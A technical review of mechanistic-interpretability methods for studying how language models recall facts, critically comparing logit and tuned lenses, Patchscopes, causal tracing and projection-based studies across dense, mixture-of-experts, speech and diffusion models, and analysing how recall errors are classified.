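
The tuned lens and the logit lens give very different top tokens at early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tests GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At every layer, Gupta and colleagues recorded whether the top token was among the 10 most frequent in Wikipedia, the next 90, the next 900 or rarer. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens at Pythia's first layer were among the 10 most frequent, compared with about a third of its final predictions. About 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, the top tokens at early layers were mostly rare, probably because most of the vocabulary is rare, so a state the lens can't read will usually produce a rare token.

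Gupta and colleagues interpret the tuned-lens result as a strategy in which the model guesses common words first and refines those guesses as it processes the context. However, a translator that gets little information from a hidden state would also do best by predicting common words, whether or not the model had guessed them. In the first of two checks for bias in the lens, Gupta and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many passages and found that the tuned lens gave frequent tokens about as much probability as the final layer does. But a well-trained translator with little information would produce the same averages.

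In a more direct check, they retrained the lens for Pythia with a thousandth of the usual weight on "the", which makes up 4–5% of the text. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, so its large influence on the training probably didn't explain its rank. The experiment doesn't show whether the prediction came from the model or the translator, since a translator can still default to common words.

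A patching experiment that doesn't use the tuned lens provides better support for it. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the tuned lens shows the valid options (A, B, C and D) rising to the top of the token ranking in the first half of the layers, after which their order keeps changing. Gupta and colleagues took the state at the answer position in a sentiment question, where the options are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it into a multiple-choice run at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top. The exception was Llama3-8B, because "neutral" stayed among its top tokens for the sentiment question although it wasn't an option.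 The tuned lens can therefore track a change that affects behaviour, but its timing needs checking for each model.

### Longer answers and Patchscopes

Both lenses score single tokens, so they can show only the next piece of a longer answer, which can be hard to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues describe a workshop in which a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of male and female word pairs (king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked high in intermediate layers, but the final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". We can't tell from the lens alone whether "co" was leading to "copilot" or to another word. Lincroft and colleagues found that the method works best when the natural continuation is a single predictable token.

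For longer answers, a researcher can supply the answer's tokens so far and apply the lens again for the next one. Gupta and colleagues did this with facts that the models recalled correctly. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. This pattern suggests that choosing the answer takes more computation than completing it. A researcher who averages over all tokens of an answer will therefore place recall at too early a layer.

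Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to describe a hidden state in words. Lincroft and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of activation patching that decodes a state with an inspection prompt, such as "Mount Everest: a mountain in Nepal. Big Ben: a clock in London. x:". The researcher inserts the state from "le" at the position of x and lets the model continue. If it writes "a tower in Seattle", the state contained enough information for the model to produce that description. The description can be any number of tokens long, and the state doesn't have to be readable through the unembedding matrix, because the model's own layers decode it.

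This decoding can add a lot of information that the hidden state didn't contain. Suppose a model fails to recall the city in the original run, but the state at "le" identifies the Space Needle. In the inspection prompt, the state passes through more layers, which may retrieve "Seattle" for the first time. The researcher would then conclude that the state contained the city when it contained only the tower's identity. In a study of recall errors, this would make an enrichment failure look like an extraction failure. Using the logit lens risks the opposite mistake, because an extraction failure looks like an enrichment failure if "Seattle" is present in the state but the lens can't read it.

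### Information that no token describes

Oskin argues that unreadable intermediate states serve a purpose, because attention heads mix information from many positions and next-word predictions would blur together if mixed this way. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models, five of them successfully, and projected each module's output through the final normalisation. At every layer, the scores from attention were at angles of 75–96° to the model's final logits, where 90° means no resemblance. The MLP outputs were at about 85° through most of the network and fell to 55° at the end. Since angles don't depend on length, normalising each output separately did not distort these measurements.

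An angle of 90° shows only that an output doesn't resemble the final prediction, not that the unembedding matrix discards the output, as Oskin claims. Oskin's intervention is more persuasive. Oskin took the vectors that attention heads copy and rotated them by 10° towards the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. This damaged predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The ratio fell to 1.05 when each position kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with others, so the extra damage came from mixing, as the argument predicts. However, the models were small and the test used general text, so it doesn't show how much factual information larger models keep in a form that the unembedding matrix can't read.

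Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for cases in which a vector can make a model give the right answer but the logit lens can't find that answer. The study used 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, with base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task, Nadaf computed a function vector by averaging the final-token states over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding this vector to the model's state on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf counted a task as steerable if this gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and as decodable if the lens put the answer's first token in the top ten more than 10% of the time at its best layer.

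| 72 combinations of task and model | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

For capitals in the Llama base model, steering produced the right answer in up to 88% of cases, depending on the wording, while the lens had it in the top ten in at most 5.6%. This gap provides little evidence that the hidden state contained a capital the lens missed, because the lens readings came from runs without steering, in which the model itself named the capital only 8% of the time. The best reading also came from the last layer, where the lens returns the model's own prediction, so the low score mostly reflects what the unsteered model was about to write.

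Nadaf also applied the lens during steered runs, which is a fairer comparison. The results varied by model. Steering raised the lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8% when the instruction-tuned Mistral named the colours of objects, but the score never exceeded 7.8% for capitals in the Llama base model. Scoring differences may explain some of the gap between the lens and steering on capitals, because the lens was scored as correct only if the capital was the next token, while steering was scored as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five.

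Two stronger decoding methods were meant to rule out the possibility that the hidden state contained the answer in different coordinates. One was a simplified tuned lens, which failed to find the answer in 13 of 14 cases (this check lists four more undecodable cases than the main count). This version only rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, so it couldn't undo even a swap of two coordinates. A full tuned lens might have done better.

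Nadaf also trained a small neural network to predict the answers from the hidden states. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on answers shuffled so they no longer matched the questions. The first network predicted the answer correctly in five of the ten undecodable cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the correct letter was among its top ten predictions 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the logit lens and 34.6% for the control.

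The control shows how easily a trained reader can appear to find information. On object colours, the real network scored at least 82% with every model, but the control scored 88–99%. There are so few common colours that a network can do well by listing them without using the state. Three of the five cases that no reader could decode involve colours. Because the control left almost no room for improvement, these three are weak evidence about whether the information was there. Shuffled answers also can't show whether a network computes part of the answer itself, for instance by deriving a word's first letter from a state that represents only the word.

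The firmest result is that even function vectors that steered a model correctly more than 90% of the time projected to fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode an instruction, such as "give the past tense", that later layers carry out. If models represent relations like "is located in" in a similar way, a lens may show which cities a hidden state makes likely but not the instruction to name a city.

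## Where do the two methods place successful recall?

The usual account of how a language model recalls a fact correctly rests mainly on two studies. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter for the answer. Geva and colleagues, in their 2023 study of recall, used attention knockout and embedding-space projection to determine what those states contain and when the model uses them. The results fit together well, but the groups disagree about which modules store the facts, and both studied old GPT models.

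### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Across 1,000 prompts, Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points (the average total effect). Restoring a single hidden state recovered much of the lost probability at two places. One was the last prompt token in the final layers, as expected. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers, where the AIE peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15. In the Space Needle prompt, restoring one vector at "le", about a third of the way through the network, would recover nearly half of the lost probability.

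The average hides some variation, because the best layer differs between prompts. When Meng and colleagues took the most effective state at the last subject token for each prompt separately, the probability of the correct object rose from 8.47% to 19.5% on average, a gain of 11 points. (Picking the best of 48 layers afterwards inflates this figure a little.)

They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention modules separately, ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, the AIE peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs, in a window centred on layer 17, and at 1.6 points for attention. Attention had a larger effect at the last prompt token, where restoring a window centred on layer 32 added about 8 points. This suggests that MLPs process the subject and attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

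To test whether the MLP computation was necessary, Meng and colleagues restored states at the last subject token while freezing the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer affected the answer. Restoring states from higher layers still had most of its effect, presumably because the necessary MLP computation had already taken place by then. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such transition between lower and higher layers.

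From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle-layer MLPs store facts. Each would take an input that identifies the subject and add properties that the model memorised in training. The additions would accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers would copy the sum to the last prompt token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, partly because earlier research had found that reordering transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little.

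The freezing experiment is good evidence that recall depends on how these MLPs process the subject, but weaker evidence that they store the facts. Tracing doesn't test the stronger conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact.

### What the subject's state contains, and when the model uses it

Causal tracing did not show what the state at the last subject token contains or when it affects the answer. Geva and colleagues first tested when, by blocking the last prompt token's attention to different positions. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other positions, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the prompt named the subject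 or the relation first.

To measure what the subject's state contains, they projected it onto the vocabulary and computed its attributes rate. This is the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words and word fragments. If 20 of the top 50 tokens for "Space Needle" occur in such passages, the rate is 40%. The rate measures how closely the tokens relate to the subject, but not whether they state true facts about it, because a token only has to occur in a passage to count.

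At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rates at the other positions measured. The subject's own token embeddings could not account for this, since the best embedding for each subject averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. Part of the rise could occur because the projection is less reliable in early layers. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because the rate was still rising in the last few layers, where projection works best.

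They then set the outputs of ten consecutive modules to zero at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence that MLPs drive enrichment.

To find extraction events, Geva and colleagues projected each attention module's output at the last prompt token and counted an event whenever the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2, 68.2% of prompts had at least one event, compared with 31.3% when they projected MLP outputs instead. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the 68.2% to 30.2%. The remaining events could come from subject information that had reached the last token through other positions, or from guesses based on the relation alone. In prompts without an extraction event, several modules could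 each add a little to the right answer without any of them ranking it first, so these prompts don't necessarily use another mechanism.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether extraction depends on enrichment. They gave the later attention modules subject states from much earlier layers, as if enrichment had stopped there, and the extraction rate fell by up to half. Replacing the states at the other positions with early ones lowered the rate less, so the words that express the relation seem to need little processing before the model can use them.

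Patching shows that the state at the last subject token affects the answer, and projection shows that the same state encodes many related words. Neither result establishes the other, so the two methods complement each other. They also agree on the layers involved. The attention window that restored the most at the last prompt token was centred on layer 32, and most extraction events occurred in the upper layers.

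However, the right object can rank well below first in an "enriched" subject state. At the extraction events, it ranked 999.5th on average in the subject's state, which is within the top 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary but outside the top 1%. A few very poor ranks could have made this average worse. If the model finds the right object even when the object ranks that low, a strict cutoff on rank could classify some successful enrichment as failure.

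### Which modules store the facts?

Meng and colleagues place facts in the middle-layer MLPs, whereas Geva and colleagues emphasise the lower ones. The difference may come from their experiments. Restoring an early MLP's output in a corrupted run leaves the noisy embedding in the residual stream, so later MLPs still receive damaged input and the restoration may help little. The output of a middle-layer window is closer to the finished result and needs less processing by later layers. Zeroing early MLPs in a clean run removes their outputs from the input to every later layer, so the damage is large. Lower MLPs could therefore be necessary for enrichment, while the middle ones come closest to being sufficient to restore the answer. The measures also differ, since Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the answer and Geva and colleagues counted related words in the subject's state.

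The other disagreement is about attention. In Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, attention heads only copy what the MLPs have retrieved. Geva and colleagues used Dar and colleagues' method to build a table of the tokens that each head promotes for a given input token. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten tokens that some head promotes for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, these links between subject and answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads that appeared most often contained hundreds of such links.

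Such a table is only an approximation, because it describes what a head does with a plain token embedding, while in a real run the head receives a state that many layers have changed. It also doesn't show that the model relied on the link. But if heads do store some facts, they could supply "Seattle" when the subject's state identifies the tower without favouring its city, which is compatible with the object's low average rank at the subject. Part of the retrieval would then happen during extraction, so enrichment and extraction would be less distinct than the two-stage account suggests.

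### Newer dense models

Meng and colleagues had already seen some variation between models. In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, they found the same early site at the last subject token, but attention in the first few layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention parameters might store more of the facts in these models, or that models with fewer layers might have to gather the words of the subject's name in just one or two layers.

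Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered prompts. When they restored module outputs at the last subject token, GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar peak in early MLPs. The Qwen models, and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, also had high effects in early attention. Choe and colleagues then ran a version of the freezing experiment on the layers with the most concentrated effects, with a different result:

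| Model | Drop in AIE, MLP frozen | Drop in AIE, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues suspected that freezing attention was too weak a test, since information can take another route. They zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top tokens were related to the subject. In the Qwen models, removing early attention greatly reduced this count, and they concluded that early attention stores a substantial part of these models' facts.

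The conclusion about storage doesn't follow from this. Early attention carries information from "Space" and "Need" to "le", so removing it can leave the model without the subject's full name, wherever it stores the facts. This would also explain the table, because once the experimenter has restored a state that already contains the full name, freezing attention from then on has little effect, but the MLPs still have to process the name. The difference doesn't follow model families neatly, because LLaMA-3.2-3B also had a large drop when Choe and colleagues removed early attention.

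The account's claims about timing have held up better. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B usually finish processing the subject by the early-middle layers, though often through several non-adjacent layers and with backup paths available.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the single MLP in each layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that many localisation methods designed for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, don't transfer easily to this design. For example, restoring a layer's whole output doesn't show which expert was responsible.

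In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) separated the experts' contributions in two models. They added noise to the subject, restored clean expert outputs at the last prompt token, and measured the change in the logit difference between the true object and a false one. For each model, they chose a layer and an expert using 128 prompts and tested them on another 128.

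In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring layer 44 of 48 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. One expert accounted for 51.4% of this gain. Inserting the same expert's output from a prompt about a different fact gave no benefit, so the expert contributed something specific to the fact. Restoring the expert never made the true object the model's top prediction, though. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts, the selected expert in layer 19 did worse than the other active expert, but the pair the router chose did better than other pairs.

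Lu and colleagues patched only the last prompt token, so they didn't test whether mixture-of-experts models enrich the subject in the same way. They did find that feed-forward modules can help produce the answer at the end of the prompt, where Meng and colleagues had found attention to be more important. Lu and colleagues tested no dense model, so we can't tell from their results whether this is specific to mixture-of-experts models.

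### Spoken questions

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that accepts speech uses the same recall mechanism for spoken and written questions. They used SpiritLM, which turns audio into discrete tokens and processes them with a network based on Llama 2. They traced 754 factual prompts from Meng and colleagues' collection, using synthetic speech for the spoken versions.

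SpiritLM's AIE pattern with written prompts was almost identical to that of the text model it is built on, with strong effects at the subject's tokens. With spoken prompts, the effects were much smaller and more spread out, although some remained at the subject in both MLPs and attention modules.

Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism carries over only partially, but they can't rule out problems with the data or the alignment between speech and text. For example, a speech-recognition model got 19% of the words in the synthetic prompts wrong. A speech token also covers only a short slice of sound, so restoring one returns less of the subject's name than restoring a text token does. That alone could weaken the trace even if the model recalled facts the same way for speech as for text.

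### When the subject's state can depend on the question

In a left-to-right model, the causal mask keeps the state at "le" from depending on "is in downtown". Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, don't have this restriction because every position can attend to every other. If the order of enrichment and extraction depends on the causal mask, that order should change in these models.

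Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and the diffusion model Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the left-to-right model used to initialise Dream. They added noise to the subject and measured the normalised AIE, the average share of the lost probability recovered by restoring a component. All four models had an early site in the lower and middle MLPs at the last subject token, but the peaks were lower in the diffusion models. Among the third of facts that each model answered most confidently, the peak was 31.0% for LLaDA against 85.9% for LLaMA, and 52.6% for Dream against 77.0% for Qwen.

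Differences in confidence don't explain the gap. When Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities, LLaDA's peak was still 18–57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41–72% of Qwen's. They conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. But part of the gap may come from the method. In a diffusion model, the restored state at "le" can take in corrupted information from the words after it, which can't happen in a left-to-right model.

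Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a larger departure from the usual account. They also studied LLaDA-8B, but hid the subject behind mask tokens instead of adding noise. Restoring layers 0 to 8 together recovered 0.936 of the lost probability. Within that block, the attention module in layer 0 recovered 0.238 by itself and the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.781, while the combination recovered 0.943. (Restoring ten layers at a time also produced a second MLP peak at layers 18 to 25. Guo and colleagues consider this an artefact, because no single MLP there contributed more than about 0.03.)

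Guo and colleagues then restricted which tokens the subject could attend to in layer 0. The attention module kept 84% of its effect when the subject could attend only to the words expressing the relation, but 21% when it could attend only to other parts of its own name. So in LLaDA the relation reaches the subject's position in the first layer, before the MLPs look up the fact. The same happened in Dream, and when they showed the model the object and hid the subject. In the account based on GPT models, the subject and relation come together only at the last prompt token, after enrichment. That order seems to be a consequence of the causal mask, not a requirement of factual recall.

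A left-to-right model has a similar opportunity if part of the question comes before the subject. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct club depends on the year. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, and kept a fact only if the model answered correctly for at least two years in which the correct answers differed.

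Attention knockout revealed two routes from the year to the answer. In the early and middle layers, the subject's tokens take in information about the year. From the middle layers onwards, the last prompt token also attends to the year directly. To test the first route, Niwa and colleagues patched the state at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with a different year. This raised the logit of the club for the first year and lowered that of the club for the second, while the logits of the player's other clubs changed little. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The model had therefore mostly combined the year with this player before extraction began.

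Niwa and colleagues next replaced either the relation or the year and looked for attention heads whose attention to the subject changed more when the relation was replaced. Removing what the top 10% of these heads took from the last subject token changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of prompts. Doing the same for comparable heads chosen at random changed it in only 8–12%. This fits the idea that attention heads select an attribute according to the relation.

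The direct route fits the older account less well, because extraction here depends on MLPs as well as attention. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only the information that the last prompt token takes from the year, they recovered 37–49% of the logit difference between the two clubs. Almost all of this recovery disappeared when they froze the MLPs at that position. Attention carries information about the year to the last token, and MLPs in the upper layers convert it into a logit difference between the clubs.

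The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and most prompts use both. The route through the subject provides 64–75% of the combined effect for questions about political or other positions held, but 20–46% for questions about sports teams. When asked which club a player belonged to in a given year, a model could name the wrong one because the subject's state already favours the wrong year, or because the model processes the year badly at the last token. The first error would look like an enrichment failure, even if the model had stored every club in the player's career.

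## Where does recall break when the answer is wrong?

When recall succeeds, the two methods point to the subject's tokens in the lower and middle layers and to the last prompt token in the upper layers. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked which of these places is at fault when a model gets a fact wrong. In the March version of their study, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, they sorted errors by causal effect and checked the result with embedding-space projection. In the June revision, they reversed the methods' roles, sorting errors by projection and checking the result with causal effects.

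In one example from the March version, the model answered "January" when the right answer was "Australia", where the multinational company Orica is based. In another, it answered "Paris" for a twin city of Toulouse, when the twin cities include Bologna, Chongqing and Atlanta. The first answer suggests that the model retrieved nothing useful about Orica. The second has an obvious connection to Toulouse, so the model had probably retrieved something about the city and then picked the wrong item. Yu and colleagues called these early-site and late-site errors in March, and enrichment and extraction failures in June.

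| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Method for sorting errors | Causal effect | Embedding-space projection |
| Method for checking the groups | Embedding-space projection | Causal effect |
| Models | Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-J, GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B-chat, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Llama-2 errors sorted | 6,097 | 25,478 |
| Early-site errors / enrichment failures (Llama-2) | 31.9% | 22.1% |
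| Late-site errors / extraction failures (Llama-2) | 68.1% | 77.9% |

Both versions use ParaRel prompts and take the most probable capitalised token as the model's answer. For the March version, Yu and colleagues looked up other correct objects in Wikidata, so that any real twin city of Toulouse counted as correct. For the June version, they kept only relations with a single correct object, which excluded questions like the one about Toulouse.

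The two sorting rules give similar totals for Llama-2, but they may not put the same errors in the same groups. Two unrelated rules with these proportions would agree on about 60% of errors, because both put most errors in the second group. Neither version reports how often the rules agree on individual errors.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Ordinary causal tracing starts from a correct answer, destroys it with noise, and looks for the states that bring it back. When the model answers wrongly, there is no correct run to take states from. Yu and colleagues therefore reversed the design, so that the noise weakens the error and the experimenter looks for the states that bring the error back. In the March version, the procedure has three runs:

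1. In the wrong run, the model processes the prompt normally and favours a wrong object o′ over the true object o. The experimenter saves the internal states and computes y = log(P(o′)/P(o)), which is positive because the wrong object is more probable.
2. In the noised run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embedding of the subject's first token and computes the log ratio again. If it has fallen, the experimenter keeps the noise sample and calls the new value y*. Otherwise the experimenter discards the sample and draws another, until there are ten.
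3. In the third run, the noise stays in place, but the experimenter overwrites one state with the saved state from the wrong run and computes the log ratio y*,restored.

The indirect effect of the state is then

IE = y*,restored − y*

Invented numbers for the Toulouse prompt show how this works:

| Run | P(Paris) | P(Atlanta) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong run | 30% | 0.01% | 8.0 |
| Noised run | 2% | 0.2% | 2.3 |
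| Noised run with one state put back | 10% | 0.05% | 5.3 |

The noise lowers the log ratio by 5.7, and restoring one state from the run that gave the wrong answer raises it by 3.0. This increase is the indirect effect, and it means the state carries much of what makes the model prefer Paris to Atlanta.

### Does the noise restore recall?

Yu and colleagues describe the noised run as more truthful and treat the wrong run as the corrupted one, in which modules fail to compute the representations needed for the right answer. This only makes sense if the noise restores some of the failed recall, which it doesn't do in the invented example. The noised model no longer has the information that the city is Toulouse, so it spreads its probability over many cities. Paris loses its advantage, and Atlanta gains a little because it is a well-known city.

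Real noise probably works in much the same way. To destroy recall, Meng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15 to subjects. Yu and colleagues found that this was often too weak to change the log ratio much, so in March they raised the standard deviation to 1. Far stronger noise of the same kind is unlikely to help a model remember a fact.

The noise samples that passed the selection lowered the log ratio from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, so the typical noised run still favoured the wrong answer. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong object went from being about 120,000 times as probable as the true one to about ten times as probable.

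The log ratio is a logit difference, so it can fall just because the wrong object loses probability. Neither version reports the two probabilities separately, which would show whether the true object's probability rose.

The selection step doesn't help much either. About 71% of the noise samples lowered the ratio, but this is weak evidence that noise pushes the model towards the truth. The wrong object is by definition the model's top capitalised token, so almost any large disturbance is likely to reduce its lead. Neither version includes a simple control that replaces the true object with another of the same kind, such as Lisbon for Toulouse. If 71% of noise samples also shifted the model from Paris towards Lisbon, the selection would have nothing to do with truth.

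The indirect effects still show which states carry the information that leads the model to output its wrong answer, but not which states would have to change for it to recall the right one.

### Sorting by causal effect

Yu and colleagues averaged the indirect effects over all of Llama-2's errors and found that they were large in two groups of components: lower-layer MLPs at the subject's tokens, and upper-layer attention modules and MLPs at the last prompt token. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL had similar patterns.

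They then sorted individual errors by comparing the two sites. For each error, they averaged the indirect effects at the last prompt token over the upper half of the layers and subtracted the average at the first subject token over the lower half:

ΔIE = mean IE(upper half, last prompt token) − mean IE(lower half, first subject token)

An error with a negative difference counts as early-site, and any other error counts as late-site. For example, averages of 0.6 for the upper half and 0.4 for the lower half give a difference of 0.2, so the error is late-site. The rule has no category for errors that involve both sites or neither, and an error with a difference of 0.01 gets the same label as one with a difference of 2. After the sorting, early-site errors had their largest effects in the lower layers and late-site errors in the upper layers, but this adds no evidence because the rule used that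 same pattern to sort them.

A large effect at one site also doesn't mean the site is broken. Suppose the early layers process "Toulouse" correctly, but later attention heads retrieve Paris by mistake. Putting the subject's state from the wrong run back into the noised run gives the later layers the information that the city is Toulouse, and they produce Paris again. The early site then has a large effect although nothing went wrong there. Conversely, if the model has no stored information about Orica and "January" comes mostly from the wording of the prompt, noise on the name disrupts little. All the effects are then small, and the label depends on which of two small averages happens to be larger.

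Causal tracing finds the same two sites for correct answers. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that these components matter for recall and that their failure causes errors. A simpler explanation is that information about the subject takes the same route through the model whether the answer is right or wrong. It starts at the subject's tokens and has to reach the last prompt token in either case.

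The March rule also has a problem with longer names because it uses the first subject token. Anything the model retrieves about the Space Needle must appear at a token after "Space", and the rule ignores that token. In June, Yu and colleagues measured the last subject token instead.

The best evidence in the March version comes from projection. For each layer, Yu and colleagues took the dot product of the module outputs with the true object's vector in the unembedding matrix, and averaged it separately over correct answers, early-site errors and late-site errors. The lower MLPs contributed about as much to the true object in late-site errors as in correct answers, but much less in early-site errors. The upper attention modules contributed less in both kinds of error than in correct answers.

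The sorting rule is based on causal effects, not on which tokens a module favours, so it doesn't guarantee the result for the MLPs. Despite its flaws, the rule therefore seems to separate errors with a lot of information about the true object from errors with little. The result for attention is less informative because the groups differ in whether the model gave the right answer. We would expect the modules that help produce the answer to favour the true object less in the errors.

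### Sorting by projection

The June rule measures the information about the true object directly. Yu and colleagues projected each layer's MLP output at the last subject token onto the vocabulary and took the true object's best rank across all layers. If that rank was within the top 1% of the vocabulary, they classed the error as an extraction failure, and otherwise as an enrichment failure. The top 1% is 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for Pythia and GPT-J.

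Suppose Llama-2 gives the wrong city for the Space Needle. If "Seattle" ranks around 5,000th in 31 of the model's layers but 300th in the remaining one, the error is an extraction failure. This diagnosis assumes that the MLPs had made the city available and that attention failed to select it.

By this rule, extraction failures made up 77.9% of the errors for Llama-2, 69.8% for Pythia and 32.7% for GPT-J. Using the same measure, Yu and colleagues found the object in the top 1% in at least one layer for the vast majority of questions that the models answered correctly.

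Taking the best of many layers makes the test much easier to pass than "top 1%" suggests. A token with a random rank has a 1% chance of passing at any one layer. If the layers were independent, its chance of passing at least once in 32 layers would be

1 − 0.99^32 ≈ 27.5%

For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the figure is 24.5%. More than a quarter of Llama-2's true enrichment failures could therefore be misclassified as extraction failures by chance. If a share c of the unenriched errors passes by chance, the rule detects only 1 − c of them, so the true share of enrichment failures is the observed share divided by 1 − c.

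| Model | Extraction failures reported | Chance of passing | Extraction failures after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 77.9% | 27.5% | about 70% |
| Pythia | 69.8% | 27.5% | about 58% |
| GPT-J | 32.7% | 24.5% | about 11% |

These corrected figures are only illustrations, because real layers aren't independent and real objects aren't random tokens. Neighbouring layers may rank similar tokens highly, which would give an object fewer separate chances to pass. But a country's name may rank well above a random token whenever the subject looks like a company or a place, which would make lucky passes more common.

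The chance rate has to be measured, and neither version reports one in the main text or the appendices. The most useful control would measure how often other objects of the same relation reach the top 1%, such as "Canada" or "Germany" for Orica. If they reach it nearly as often as "Australia", a high rank for "Australia" shows only that the model represents Orica as something that comes from a country.

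The high pass rate for correct answers shows that the projection usually registers the object when recall succeeds, but not how often it registers an object that the model hasn't recalled. Some of the questions also contain their answers. One sample prompt asks who produced the Honda RA272, so a high rank for "Honda" at the end of that name could come from copying rather than recall.

The rule can also miss enrichment. An object that just misses the top 1% at every layer counts as unenriched, even if several MLPs each add a little to its score. The object's low average rank in Geva and colleagues' extraction events suggests this may happen.

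Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has a large share of enrichment failures because it lacks general world knowledge compared with more recent models. This explanation fits Llama-2, which answered 49.7% of its questions correctly, against 26.6% for GPT-J. But it doesn't fit Pythia, which is about the same size as GPT-J and had less than half its share of enrichment failures, yet scored slightly lower, at 24.8%. Pythia could conceivably store more about each subject than GPT-J and be much worse at extracting it, but the projection may also work differently in the two models.

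The models also answered different sets of questions. For each model, Yu and colleagues dropped any question for which none of the model's top 50 tokens was capitalised. This left roughly 51,000 of about 80,000 questions for Llama-2, 41,000 for Pythia and 32,000 for GPT-J.

### Errors that may not be failures of recall

Several of the published examples don't fit the diagnosis well. In the June version, a model continues "Mountain City Four was formed in" with "December", and "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April". Yu and colleagues class both as enrichment failures and call such answers nonsensical. But "was formed in" can introduce a date as easily as a place, so the model may have completed a sensible sentence. If so, the model got the prompt's intended relation wrong, and the error is weak evidence of what it had retrieved about the subject. The answer "January" for Orica may have the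 same explanation.

ParaRel's paraphrases offer a way to check this. Later words can't affect the last subject token, so the true object has the same best rank there under every wording that begins with the subject, and the June rule must treat all these wordings alike. If the model outputs "Ukraine" when the prompt clearly calls for Korrespodent's country, the subject's state was good enough, and the model's date under the other wording wasn't an enrichment failure. A correct guess could produce the same result, so the check would need questions whose answers are hard to guess. Yu and colleagues had several wordings of each fact but don't report this comparison.

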